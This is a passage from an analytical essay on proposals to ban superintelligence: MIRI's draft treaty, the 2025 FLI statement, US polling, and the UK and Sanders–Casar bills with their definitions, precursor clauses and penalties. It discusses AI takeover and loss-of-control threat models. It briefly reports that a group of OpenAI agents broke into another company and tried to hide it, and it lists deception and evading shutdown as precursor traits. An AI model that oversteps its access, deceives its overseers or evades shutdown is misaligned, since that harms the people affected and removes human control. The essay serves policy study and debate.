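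A member may leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Once outside the treaty, it may face force under Article XII. Arms control treaties rarely require this much of a departing member. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite the sanctions that followed, and MIRI wants to prevent a repetition. MIRI also mentions a harsher option, in which American and Chinese officials would install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

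The authors accept that agreeing to stop for five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. They also don't trust a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to rely on.

### The premise test, clause by clause

| Clause | Claims it depends on | What would be enough if they were false |
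|---|---|---|
| Training limits (Article IV) | Unknown threshold | A limit just below the known danger |
| Monitoring of small clusters (Article V) | Any developer | Inspections of the leading companies |
| Research ban (Article VIII) | AI can improve without more computation | Training limits alone |
| Force against outsiders (Article XII) | Any developer, no recovery | Sanctions, or a response after the first harm |
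| No end date, and surrender of chips on leaving (Article XV) | Misalignment, no recovery | A fixed term and ordinary notice |

Every row depends on reach, since without it there is nothing to prevent. The research ban also depends on a claim outside the six premises, that AI can improve without more computation. There is strong evidence for this claim, but much less that a ban could stop people from finding better methods.

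The training limits are so low because the drafts assume that no one knows where the danger point lies. Article I gives this uncertainty as the stated reason for forbidding steps toward that point. The presumption in Article II depends on the same premise, since it makes little sense to treat a run as an attempt at superintelligence if everyone knows the run is too small to produce one.

The case for using force against outsiders depends on the same two premises as the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. It also depends on the speed of the threat, because Article XII justifies striking first by "the scale and speed" of the threat.

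Without the belief that such an AI would be misaligned, member countries might still want to stop a non-member from building a superintelligence that obeyed it, but each member would also have a reason to want its own. The coalition would be much harder to hold together, since the United States and China would be competing to build one instead of trying to avoid a common disaster.

### What fear of war or misuse would support

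Scher and colleagues also cite dangers that don't involve a takeover. AI might let one country disable another's nuclear deterrent, which could tempt either to strike first. Terrorists might use it to design biological weapons. The authors think humanity could probably survive such disasters, so they treat these dangers as secondary reasons for a halt.

Someone who feared only war between the great powers could support much of the text. The United States and China would each want to know where the other's chips were, what it was training and whether it was about to gain a decisive lead. That justifies registers, inspectors and equal limits on training. It does not require a cap below the level both countries have already reached, or oversight of a university with 17 chips. A research ban would help only if one country could make a secret breakthrough. The withdrawal clause would look excessive,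 and strikes on countries outside the treaty could themselves start the war.

Fear of misuse supports a different set of rules. The agreement's limit on further training of existing models would make it harder to train a downloaded model to help with weapons, and its restrictions on selling chips resemble existing controls on dangerous materials. But the agreement would let people keep using every existing model, including any that already help with weapons. Governments worried mainly about terrorists would start with those models and with rules on dangerous data and abilities, and would see little reason to stop a model that was good at everything except biology.

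Together, the two fears would justify keeping much of Articles III to VII and the inspections in Article X, probably with higher limits. They would not justify a general research ban, bombing a country for training a harmless model, or a halt without an end date. Those are the most controversial parts of the agreement, and they depend on the fear of takeover.

### Political will and the passage of time

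The authors say that no government is ready to sign. As of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop AI development. Signing would mean giving up useful technology, and the United States would lose its lead. Inspections might expose military and commercial secrets. The authors accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

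In its 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for example after an alarming near miss. It also proposes starting with smaller steps. The two countries could first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open a channel between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. Negotiations on verified limits would follow. Most of these early steps would be worthwhile even without any of the six premises, so governments could begin without agreeing about takeover.

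Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it would become less effective as methods improved and chips spread. Governments might also start hiding AI projects once they understood the stakes. Even after signing, world leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

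## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, a month before MIRI published its November agreement. The statement calls, in one sentence, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which a short preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stay in force at least until most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until there was "strong public buy-in".

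About 65,000 people signed the statement within weeks, according to the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The 2023 pause letter had fewer than half as many signatures after six weeks. The signers of the 2025 statement included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

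### How it differs from the 2023 letters

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None | Development of superintelligence |
| Length | At least six months | None | No end date |
| Condition for lifting | Unclear, perhaps shared safety protocols | None | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |

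The pause letter asked a few labs to stop work they were about to do. The October 2025 statement concerned superintelligence, which nobody had built, so a company could have accepted its demand without withdrawing any products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the change in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, because opponents had spent years using the pause letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, even those who had not wanted a pause. He signed the new statement, which he read as a demand that nobody take a step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions.

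The new statement is also clearer about how the ban would end. Its wording, "not lifted before", sets two minimum conditions, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met.

### Who would judge the consensus

The institute did not name a judge or say how much agreement counts as broad. The choice of experts could decide the result. If only staff at the leading AI companies voted, people with a financial interest would decide. If everyone who attends the main AI conferences voted, most voters would never have worked on a frontier model. Tegmark wants independent experts with no money at stake.

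It is harder to see what evidence could convince them before any superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised this problem in *Superintelligence*, a debate with Tegmark carried by the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He argued that researchers cannot establish safety by speculation and have to build the system, or at least large parts of it, and study it under constraints.

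Tegmark answered with the example of nuclear power. He said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. But engineers can make that calculation because they can test pumps, pipes and fuel separately and combine the results. Ball noted that aviation regulators similarly check claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, and don't ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane won't crash. He doubted that anyone could write comparable standards for something as general as an AI model.

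Scientists could still study weaker systems during the ban. Whether that would ever produce a consensus depends on whether good behaviour in weak systems carries over to much stronger ones, which Christiano and Yudkowsky have long disputed. If it does, the evidence could accumulate over some years. If it doesn't, the ban might never end, because the decisive experiment would be to build the superintelligence that the ban prohibits. The experts would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that people can only bring the risk down to a tolerable level, which the institute did not define.

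### What public buy-in adds

If scientists agreed that a company could build a superintelligence safely but the public still objected, the ban would continue. The second condition therefore does not depend on the six premises. Even if every premise were false, a person could hold that a few companies should not transform everyone's work and politics without permission.

Even if a superintelligence could be controlled, the public might object to whoever controlled it, as with PauseAI's demand for democratic control. One signer gave almost exactly this reason in *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a post on a rationalist forum, arguing that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not its benefits. Aguirre, who runs the institute, similarly complained that the developers had never asked humanity whether their plan was acceptable.

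The second condition is vague, because the institute did not say whether the public means one country's citizens or the world's, or how large a majority would be "strong". Public opinion can also shift for reasons unrelated to safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembered colleagues there saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it. A successful advertising campaign could therefore satisfy this condition, leaving only the first to protect against an unsafe system.

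One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that fire, the printing press and the car would all have failed such a test, so the statement looked like an excuse to suppress AI more or less for ever. The comparison holds for the second condition, since few technologies have needed majority approval in advance. But none of these technologies could plausibly have ended human control, and people could gradually correct their harms.

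### Why people signed

The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and disempowerment, through the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, to national security risks and "even potential human ...". A person could sign because of any one of these concerns.

The signers' own comments, which the institute collected in its announcement, are just as varied. The copy on its website is by Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, and carries a later date than the launch. These are some of the reasons people gave:

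- **Loss of control.** The actor Stephen Fry expected a power that people "could neither understand nor control". Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wanted developers to know that the technology could not escape human control before they released it.
- **Misuse as well as misalignment.** Bengio wanted AI that could not harm people through either, and a much stronger public say.
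- **Rights and equality.** Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, thought AI could help with both but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatened "the very foundations of our common humanity".
- **Morality.** Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous.
- **Commercial exploitation.** The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertisements.

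Fry and Wolfsthal come closest to the takeover argument, though neither said the loss of control would be sudden. Moore's moral objection might still apply even if superintelligence were proven safe. Gordon-Levitt's complaint doesn't depend on any of the six premises, and a ban on superintelligence would do little about it, because far weaker systems can already do what he described. Nate Soares of MIRI, who accepts the whole takeover argument, also signed. According to Mowshowitz, Soares would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

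Stuart Russell, who had helped with the pause letter, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a requirement for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. His description fits the first condition well, because regulators routinely treat medicines the same way, keeping them off the market until a company shows that they are safe. But it leaves out the second condition, under which a system that met every safety requirement could still be illegal.

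### Ball's objections and the replies

According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly and said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Ball feared that the global coordination needed to stop everyone from building a superintelligence could produce an organisation with essentially unchecked power. In the debate, he said that somebody would have to do the research needed to lift the ban, so governments might authorise one group to do it, and that group would hold a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel. He also doubted that countries would cooperate enough for the ban to work.

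He also worried that any legal definition of what was banned would catch useful systems. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, sped up AI research and outperformed people at law and coding, without posing the danger Tegmark feared. He thought that in practice officials would allow GPT-6 and prohibit GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening, and that companies and professions threatened by AI could then use the regulator to protect themselves.

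Among the supporters, Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first establish that they care about a goal and then work out specific plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence would be, which is true and weakens the analogy as a guide to policy. Alexander's defence holds up better, but it means that the number of signatures is not evidence of support for any particular law.

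In the debate Tegmark went further and said that a law need not define superintelligence at all. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed that it was modelled on the rules for other technologies. This differs from the proposal he had published, because a licence would apply to systems well short of superintelligence but would not require a consensus of scientists or the public's approval.

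The two men also disagreed about the size of the risk. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%, though he later said that he had made the number up on the spot because he did not consider the concept serious. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.01% risk amounts to an average loss of

0.0001 × 8.2 billion = 820,000 lives.

If a superintelligence could prevent all of the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom counts, then at Ball's estimate of the risk, a five-day delay would lose as many lives as it saved. At a 10% risk, the same calculation justifies a delay of about 13 years. The calculation counts only people now alive and assumes that waiting would remove the whole risk, but it shows why someone with Ball's estimate would find even a short ban excessive.

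People who doubt that superintelligence is near also objected. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, although he did not expect even AGI soon. Mowshowitz thought this inconsistent, because if superintelligence is far away, a reasonable ban on it would barely affect AI development for years. His argument holds if the ban begins close to superintelligence. But if nobody knows where the threshold lies, a cautious government would have to start the ban much earlier, as MIRI's agreement does, and the doubters would lose a great deal to prevent something they don't expect.

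Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also argues that a ban might block defences along with threats, because AI that could help someone create a pathogen might help scientists design a universal vaccine, or protect people from asteroids and climate change. The organisers reply that controllable tools built for specific problems can provide these benefits. AlphaFold supports their claim for protein structures, but nobody has shown that narrow tools would be enough for everything the critics list.

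### What the polls measured

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The main result was that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, made up of 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% who would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it could be made safe and controllable. Only the second group's view roughly matches the statement's first condition.

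Another 16% were ambivalent, and 16% were content for development to continue, either through normal business processes or as fast as possible. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the institute put support for the fastest option at 5%. Tegmark restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts people who were undecided or content with ordinary commercial development as opponents of a race.

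Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned its benefits and risks, and also that many researchers believed the move from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Few would have had time to question this premise about speed. They then rated the possible reasons against development almost equally: extinction (66% thought it a good reason), systems that nobody could control (66%) and the concentration of power (65%). The poll therefore gives no sign that they feared a takeover more than they feared whoever owned the technology.

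Later polls asked different questions and got very different answers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey about a bill in Congress by the polling firm Data for Progress. El Balad, an Egyptian news outlet, reported on a Quinnipiac University poll question about the pace of AI, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a Bryson Gillette survey.

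| Question | Respondents | Share for the ban or halt |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 63% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | The same voters | 21% |
| Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% |
| Pause powerful AI, slow it, keep the current pace or speed up? | Americans, September 2026 | 30%, with 47% for slowing |
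| Oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 1,000 registered voters, September 2026 | 58% |

Support for a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The bill's 68% also covers both a temporary pause and a permanent prohibition, so it can't show how many people wanted both. Most respondents chose a middle course when they could. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

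The finding that the public is alarmed about AI seems solid. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Polls are less consistent on details such as age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern about AI rose steeply with age, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

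Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. These polls also covered only the United States, where 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China. A worldwide ban that required public buy-in would also need evidence of what the Chinese public thinks.

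## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. A poll or public statement can leave that word vague, but developers who face prison need to know what the law forbids. The British and American bills define superintelligence so differently that the same system might be illegal in one country and legal in the other.

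ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti founded, wrote the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the bill as a first step toward an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it on 8 September. The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. A draft of an earlier Sanders bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites the 2025 statement's call for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. Sanders and Casar's September bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with no such conditions.

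### What the definitions measure

The preamble to the 2025 statement compares AI with people. A system that a few experts could still beat at law, engineering or politics would not meet its standard. A harmless system could meet it, because the standard measures only performance.

MIRI's agreement treats a superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so Article II also counts any unauthorised training run above the agreement's computation limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

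The British bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. In ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligence is an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, get around, subvert or otherwise defeat the authorities, which the draft lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report from the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

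This definition does not mention intelligence, so a narrow hacking program could meet it. Sobel had earlier proposed a stricter test in an amendment to another bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a superintelligence had to be able to compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and "upend international stability", which would be very hard to prove in court.

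American legislators have combined these tests. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that works by itself for long periods on broad objectives, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. It would not ban such systems. It would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who did not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

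Sanders and Casar joined a performance test and a harm test with "or", so either would be enough.

| Text | What it measures | Definition in brief | Could a developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Performance | Far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not with certainty |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | Harm, with computation as a stand-in | Able to destroy humanity; unauthorised runs above the limits count as attempts | Yes, from the planned FLOP |
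| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Performance, autonomy and harm together | Works alone, matches people in most domains, may escape control | No |
| UK bill, 2026 | Effects on the state | Can seriously damage national security by defeating the authorities | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Performance or harm | Exceeds people in most domains, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | No, though the separate pause has a FLOP threshold |

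### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The American definition changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. In the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the system must exceed human performance across "most domains".

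Suppose an examiner divides cognitive work into 20 fields, and a model is at least as good as people in 14 of them and better than people in 8 of those. Under the first wording, the model is illegal, because 14 fields are surely a broad range. Under the second, it is legal, because only the 8 fields count, and they are fewer than half.

If a leading general model of late 2026 matched people across a broad range of tasks, the first wording would have made it illegal. Its developer would have had to stop offering it, and the proposed federal agency would have supervised its destruction. The second wording allows systems that equal people without surpassing them.

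How much room remains before the limit depends on which humans the law uses for comparison, and neither description specifies this. A leading model of late 2026 may already be better than an average adult in most fields, since an average adult knows little law, medicine or mathematics, but it is much further from the limit if the comparison is with the best expert in each field. The choice of comparison could matter more than the change from "match" to "exceed".

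The later description also omits two other phrases from the September summary. One included systems that people could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which would have covered a model whose maker had merely trained it to refuse some tasks. The other counted "undermining" the US government, as well as overthrowing it, as a form of disempowering humanity. A propaganda tool might undermine a government, but overthrowing one would take a far more powerful system.

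The change may have been a correction. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reported that on 3 September Sanders's office was already describing the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence". President Trump has since made the word "superintelligence" harder to use. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he told the United Nations he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake.

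### What a developer could know before training

To comply with a performance test, a developer would have to predict a model's abilities from its training plan. Scaling laws forecast only how well a model will predict text. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that a run much smaller than earlier legal ones would comply, but would be guessing about a larger one.

A harm test is worse, because examiners can't run it even after training. They might test whether a model can break into a network, but not whether it can overthrow a government.

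Another difficulty with the British definition is that it depends on the strength of the authorities as well as that of the system. A system might become legal or illegal without changing, depending on whether the armed forces replaced their vulnerable software or let their defences decline. The developer would not know the state of those defences, because the government keeps it secret.

Both bills respond by punishing recklessness. In ControlAI's draft, a developer is reckless if there was a substantial risk that its work could lead to a superintelligence, and it either ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. The prosecution therefore doesn't have to show that anyone built a superintelligence, or would have.

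The draft does not put a number on "substantial". A jury might well decide that a 2% chance of building something able to defeat the army was substantial, although a 2% chance of most other accidents would not be. Under the draft, a developer accused of the intentional offence could not defend itself by showing that it had aimed at something beneficial or followed a voluntary code, so a company could not rely on a responsible scaling policy like Anthropic's.

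A developer might also discover by accident that a model was far stronger than planned. Under the draft, the Home Secretary would have six months to set up a scheme protecting people who report such discoveries, if they had taken the required precautions. Without that protection, a company would have a strong reason to hide the result.

### Why the drafters added precursors

A ban on finished superintelligence would come into play very late. Under the British definition, a system qualifies only when it can defeat the people who would have to enforce the ban. Both bills therefore also restrict precursors, meaning capabilities, inputs or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence. ControlAI's draft treats three kinds differently:

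- Precursor resources are measurable inputs, starting with computing power. The government would monitor them. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips, how much and for what purpose, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is close to superintelligence. The draft names four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
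- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research, and bans it outright.

A skill counts only if the system can use it independently, with people at most supplying resources or carrying out its instructions. Research counts as automated only if an AI chooses or materially influences the goals, designs or methods without a person approving them before each important stage. A company could let an agent run experiments that a researcher had approved, but it would break the law if the agent redesigned them and continued without approval.

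The rules on skills are likely to affect far more developers. If a company trained a better general model and tests showed that it broke into 30% more practice networks without help, an expert would probably call that a meaningful improvement in hacking, which is the draft's standard. The law would then presume that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and the outcome for the company would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

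The company could reduce the danger by filtering hacking material out of its training data and never rewarding successful attacks. But a model that is good at finding and repairing security holes is also good at exploiting them. The draft accounts for this by requiring the government to write rules for managing abilities that transfer to a precursor skill. If applied strictly, those rules could stop most progress in general models, even without a compute cap or an explicit pause.

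They could also reach products not usually associated with a takeover. The list of dangerous technologies includes vehicles capable of causing physical harm, so an AI that designed cars by itself might have a precursor skill. A very successful trading program might have one too. ControlAI's draft says that the burden its precautions place on each developer must be proportionate to the risk, and that the government must explain to Parliament at least every six months why the precautions go no further than necessary. These limits do not apply to the main offence, which covers anyone who deliberately tries to improve a precursor skill, so a security company that trained an AI to break into systems unaided could be committing the most serious crime in the bill.

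The American bill would ban systems that already have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), a news report from Hong Kong's HK01, also lists evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

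For existing models, this clause may matter more than the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds". AI agents had shown several of these characteristics by September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents had broken into another company and tried to hide what they were doing. The sponsors' summaries suggest a milder remedy for such systems than for superintelligence, since the new agency would supervise the removal of a dangerous capability, not necessarily the destruction of the model. Developers would first have to find a way to remove the capability. This is especially hard with deception, because a model that has learned to hide it may give the same answers as one that can no longer deceive.

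### Three test cases

A leading general model of late 2026 would not be a superintelligence under the 2025 statement as long as the best experts could still beat it in some fields. It would probably meet the American definition of 3 September and might meet the later one, depending on which humans it was compared with. The British case depends on how a court would read the word "circumvent". Ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day, so the effective limit is serious damage to national security. Sobel told Parliament that he had in mind "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and on his reading the model would be legal.

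A program that is superhuman in one science, such as AlphaFold, would not meet any definition of superintelligence. AlphaFold also took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so its developer would not have had to report it under MIRI's agreement. A program of the same size that designed dangerous viruses would also be legal under MIRI's training limits. The American precursor clause would cover such a program because it would help people design biological weapons. The British rules would cover it only if the program did nearly all the work, which would exclude a tool that a biologist directed step by step.

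The hardest case is a large group of cooperating agents. Every definition refers to an AI or a system in the singular, and none explains whether a thousand copies of a lawful model, dividing up a task and sharing what they learn, make up one system. The difference can be large. Suppose that a single agent has a 0.3% chance of breaking into a certain network, and that 1,000 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

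1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95,

or about 95%. An inspector who tested a single agent 100 times would see it fail every time in about three cases out of four, and might pass it as safe. In practice the attempts would not be independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the group's chance of success, but they can also share discoveries, which raises it.

The British draft comes closest to dealing with such groups. It requires the Home Secretary's yearly report to cover the "aggregation or coalescence" of abilities that together approach a dangerous level, but its definition of the crime does not include such combinations. A court could still treat the group as one AI system, since the draft defines an AI system only as one that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Limits on training computation would not help, because the agents need no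 new training.

| Definition | Leading general model, late 2026 | Superhuman in one science | Large group of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless the group counts as one AI that outperforms everyone |
| MIRI agreement | Existing model legal; a new one of that size illegal | Legal below the FLOP limits | Legal at monitored sites |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Arguable, but only tested, not banned | Outside | Arguable, but not banned |
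| UK bill | Probably outside; precursor rules restrict its successors | Outside, unless it develops dangerous technology by itself | Inside if it counts as one system and could defeat the authorities |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | Probably inside | Outside | Inside if it counts as one system |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | Depends on "human"; probably caught as a precursor | Outside, unless it helps design weapons | Probably caught as a precursor |

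### The American pause above 10^25 operations

Sanders and Casar would also pause work on systems well short of superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill covers "advanced" systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. The threshold is the part of the bill that a developer can easily apply in advance.

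The pause would affect every leading developer. Its threshold is ten times the 10^24 in MIRI's agreement, but still about 50 times below the largest training runs of late 2025. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer that stayed just under the threshold could match those runs in about 3.6 years. The threshold would therefore be enough for a short pause, but a long pause would depend on the yearly adjustment.

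During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. People could presumably keep using models already on the market. Read literally, though, the ban on modification would also stop companies from fixing dangerous faults in those models.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. This condition is much easier to judge than the scientific consensus the 2025 statement asks for, but it measures the department's readiness rather than the safety of AI. It would also give the president a great deal of control, because the president would nominate the department's head. An opponent of AI could leave the post empty and prolong the pause, while a supporter could nominate someone who would quickly issue weak rules.

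After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). These licensing powers would last as long as the department did.

### Penalties

The American bill is harsher on companies than the British draft but more lenient on individuals. Under the American bill, company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force it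 to dissolve and never do business again, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

Under ControlAI's draft, an individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that is up to £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million a day. The courts would also have to confiscate and normally destroy the model, its code and the equipment used to build it. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research, even if it produced nothing dangerous.

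Severe penalties for a vaguely defined crime can discourage harmless work. They may also discourage honest reporting, although the protections for people who come forward reduce that problem. But a company that expected to earn hundreds of billions from a superintelligence might treat a £2 billion fine as a business expense, which is a good reason to threaten its executives with prison.

### Applying the premise test to the two bills

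Each bill bans superintelligence, restricts work that comes before it and requires the pursuit of an international agreement. These provisions depend on different premises. If reach is false, and no system built by today's methods could overpower anyone, the ban on superintelligence would do no harm but would prohibit almost nothing. The restrictions on earlier work would still stop real work, and fear of takeover would no longer justify them. Someone who feared terrorists or criminals could still want limits on hacking and weapons design, though probably not a ban on automated research.

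Neither bill's definition depends on a system's goals, so an AI that could defeat the British army would be illegal even if it obeyed its owner perfectly. Without the misalignment premise, the ban becomes a rule against anyone holding such power. Casar was partly concerned with this when he warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". ControlAI's draft goes further by also binding the Crown, so the armed forces could not build a superintelligence either. Governments usually keep their most powerful weapons for themselves, and a government that expected its superintelligence to obey would want an exception. The case for binding the Crown therefore depends on either expecting misalignment or strongly distrusting the state.

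The case for banning automated AI research depends most on how fast AI would improve. If it improved slowly, the government could rely on the emergency direction in ControlAI's draft. This power lets it stop a project for up to six months at a time if a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level. Officials would first have to gather evidence and state their reasons. If AI research sped up as quickly as Yudkowsky fears, the danger could arrive before they had finished.

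If people could recover from a failure, it would be enough to ban the deployment of dangerous systems and punish companies whose systems did harm. The draft is not entirely consistent on this point, because it also requires plans for the case where someone has already built a superintelligence. Officials must rehearse the plans every six months, and the plans must coordinate the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police, which such a system could by definition defeat.

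The precursor rules and the offence of recklessness also depend on the threshold being unknown. If engineers knew where the danger began, Parliament could set a numerical limit and leave development below it unrestricted.

The domestic bans do not depend on the any-developer premise, but they accomplish little if it is true. ControlAI's draft does not apply to work done wholly abroad, so a company could avoid it by moving all of its work to another country. Both bills require their governments to pursue a worldwide prohibition, and the American one adds tools such as export controls. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory national pause without an international agreement. He replied that companies in other industries do not set their own limits based on how much risk they are willing to take.

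The American pause depends least on beliefs about takeover. Sanders mentioned threats to democratic institutions and the financial system, and a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Any of these could justify making companies wait for safety rules, as long as the wait was short and the rules were coming. Some supporters had a stronger reason. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

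### Prospects in Parliament and Congress

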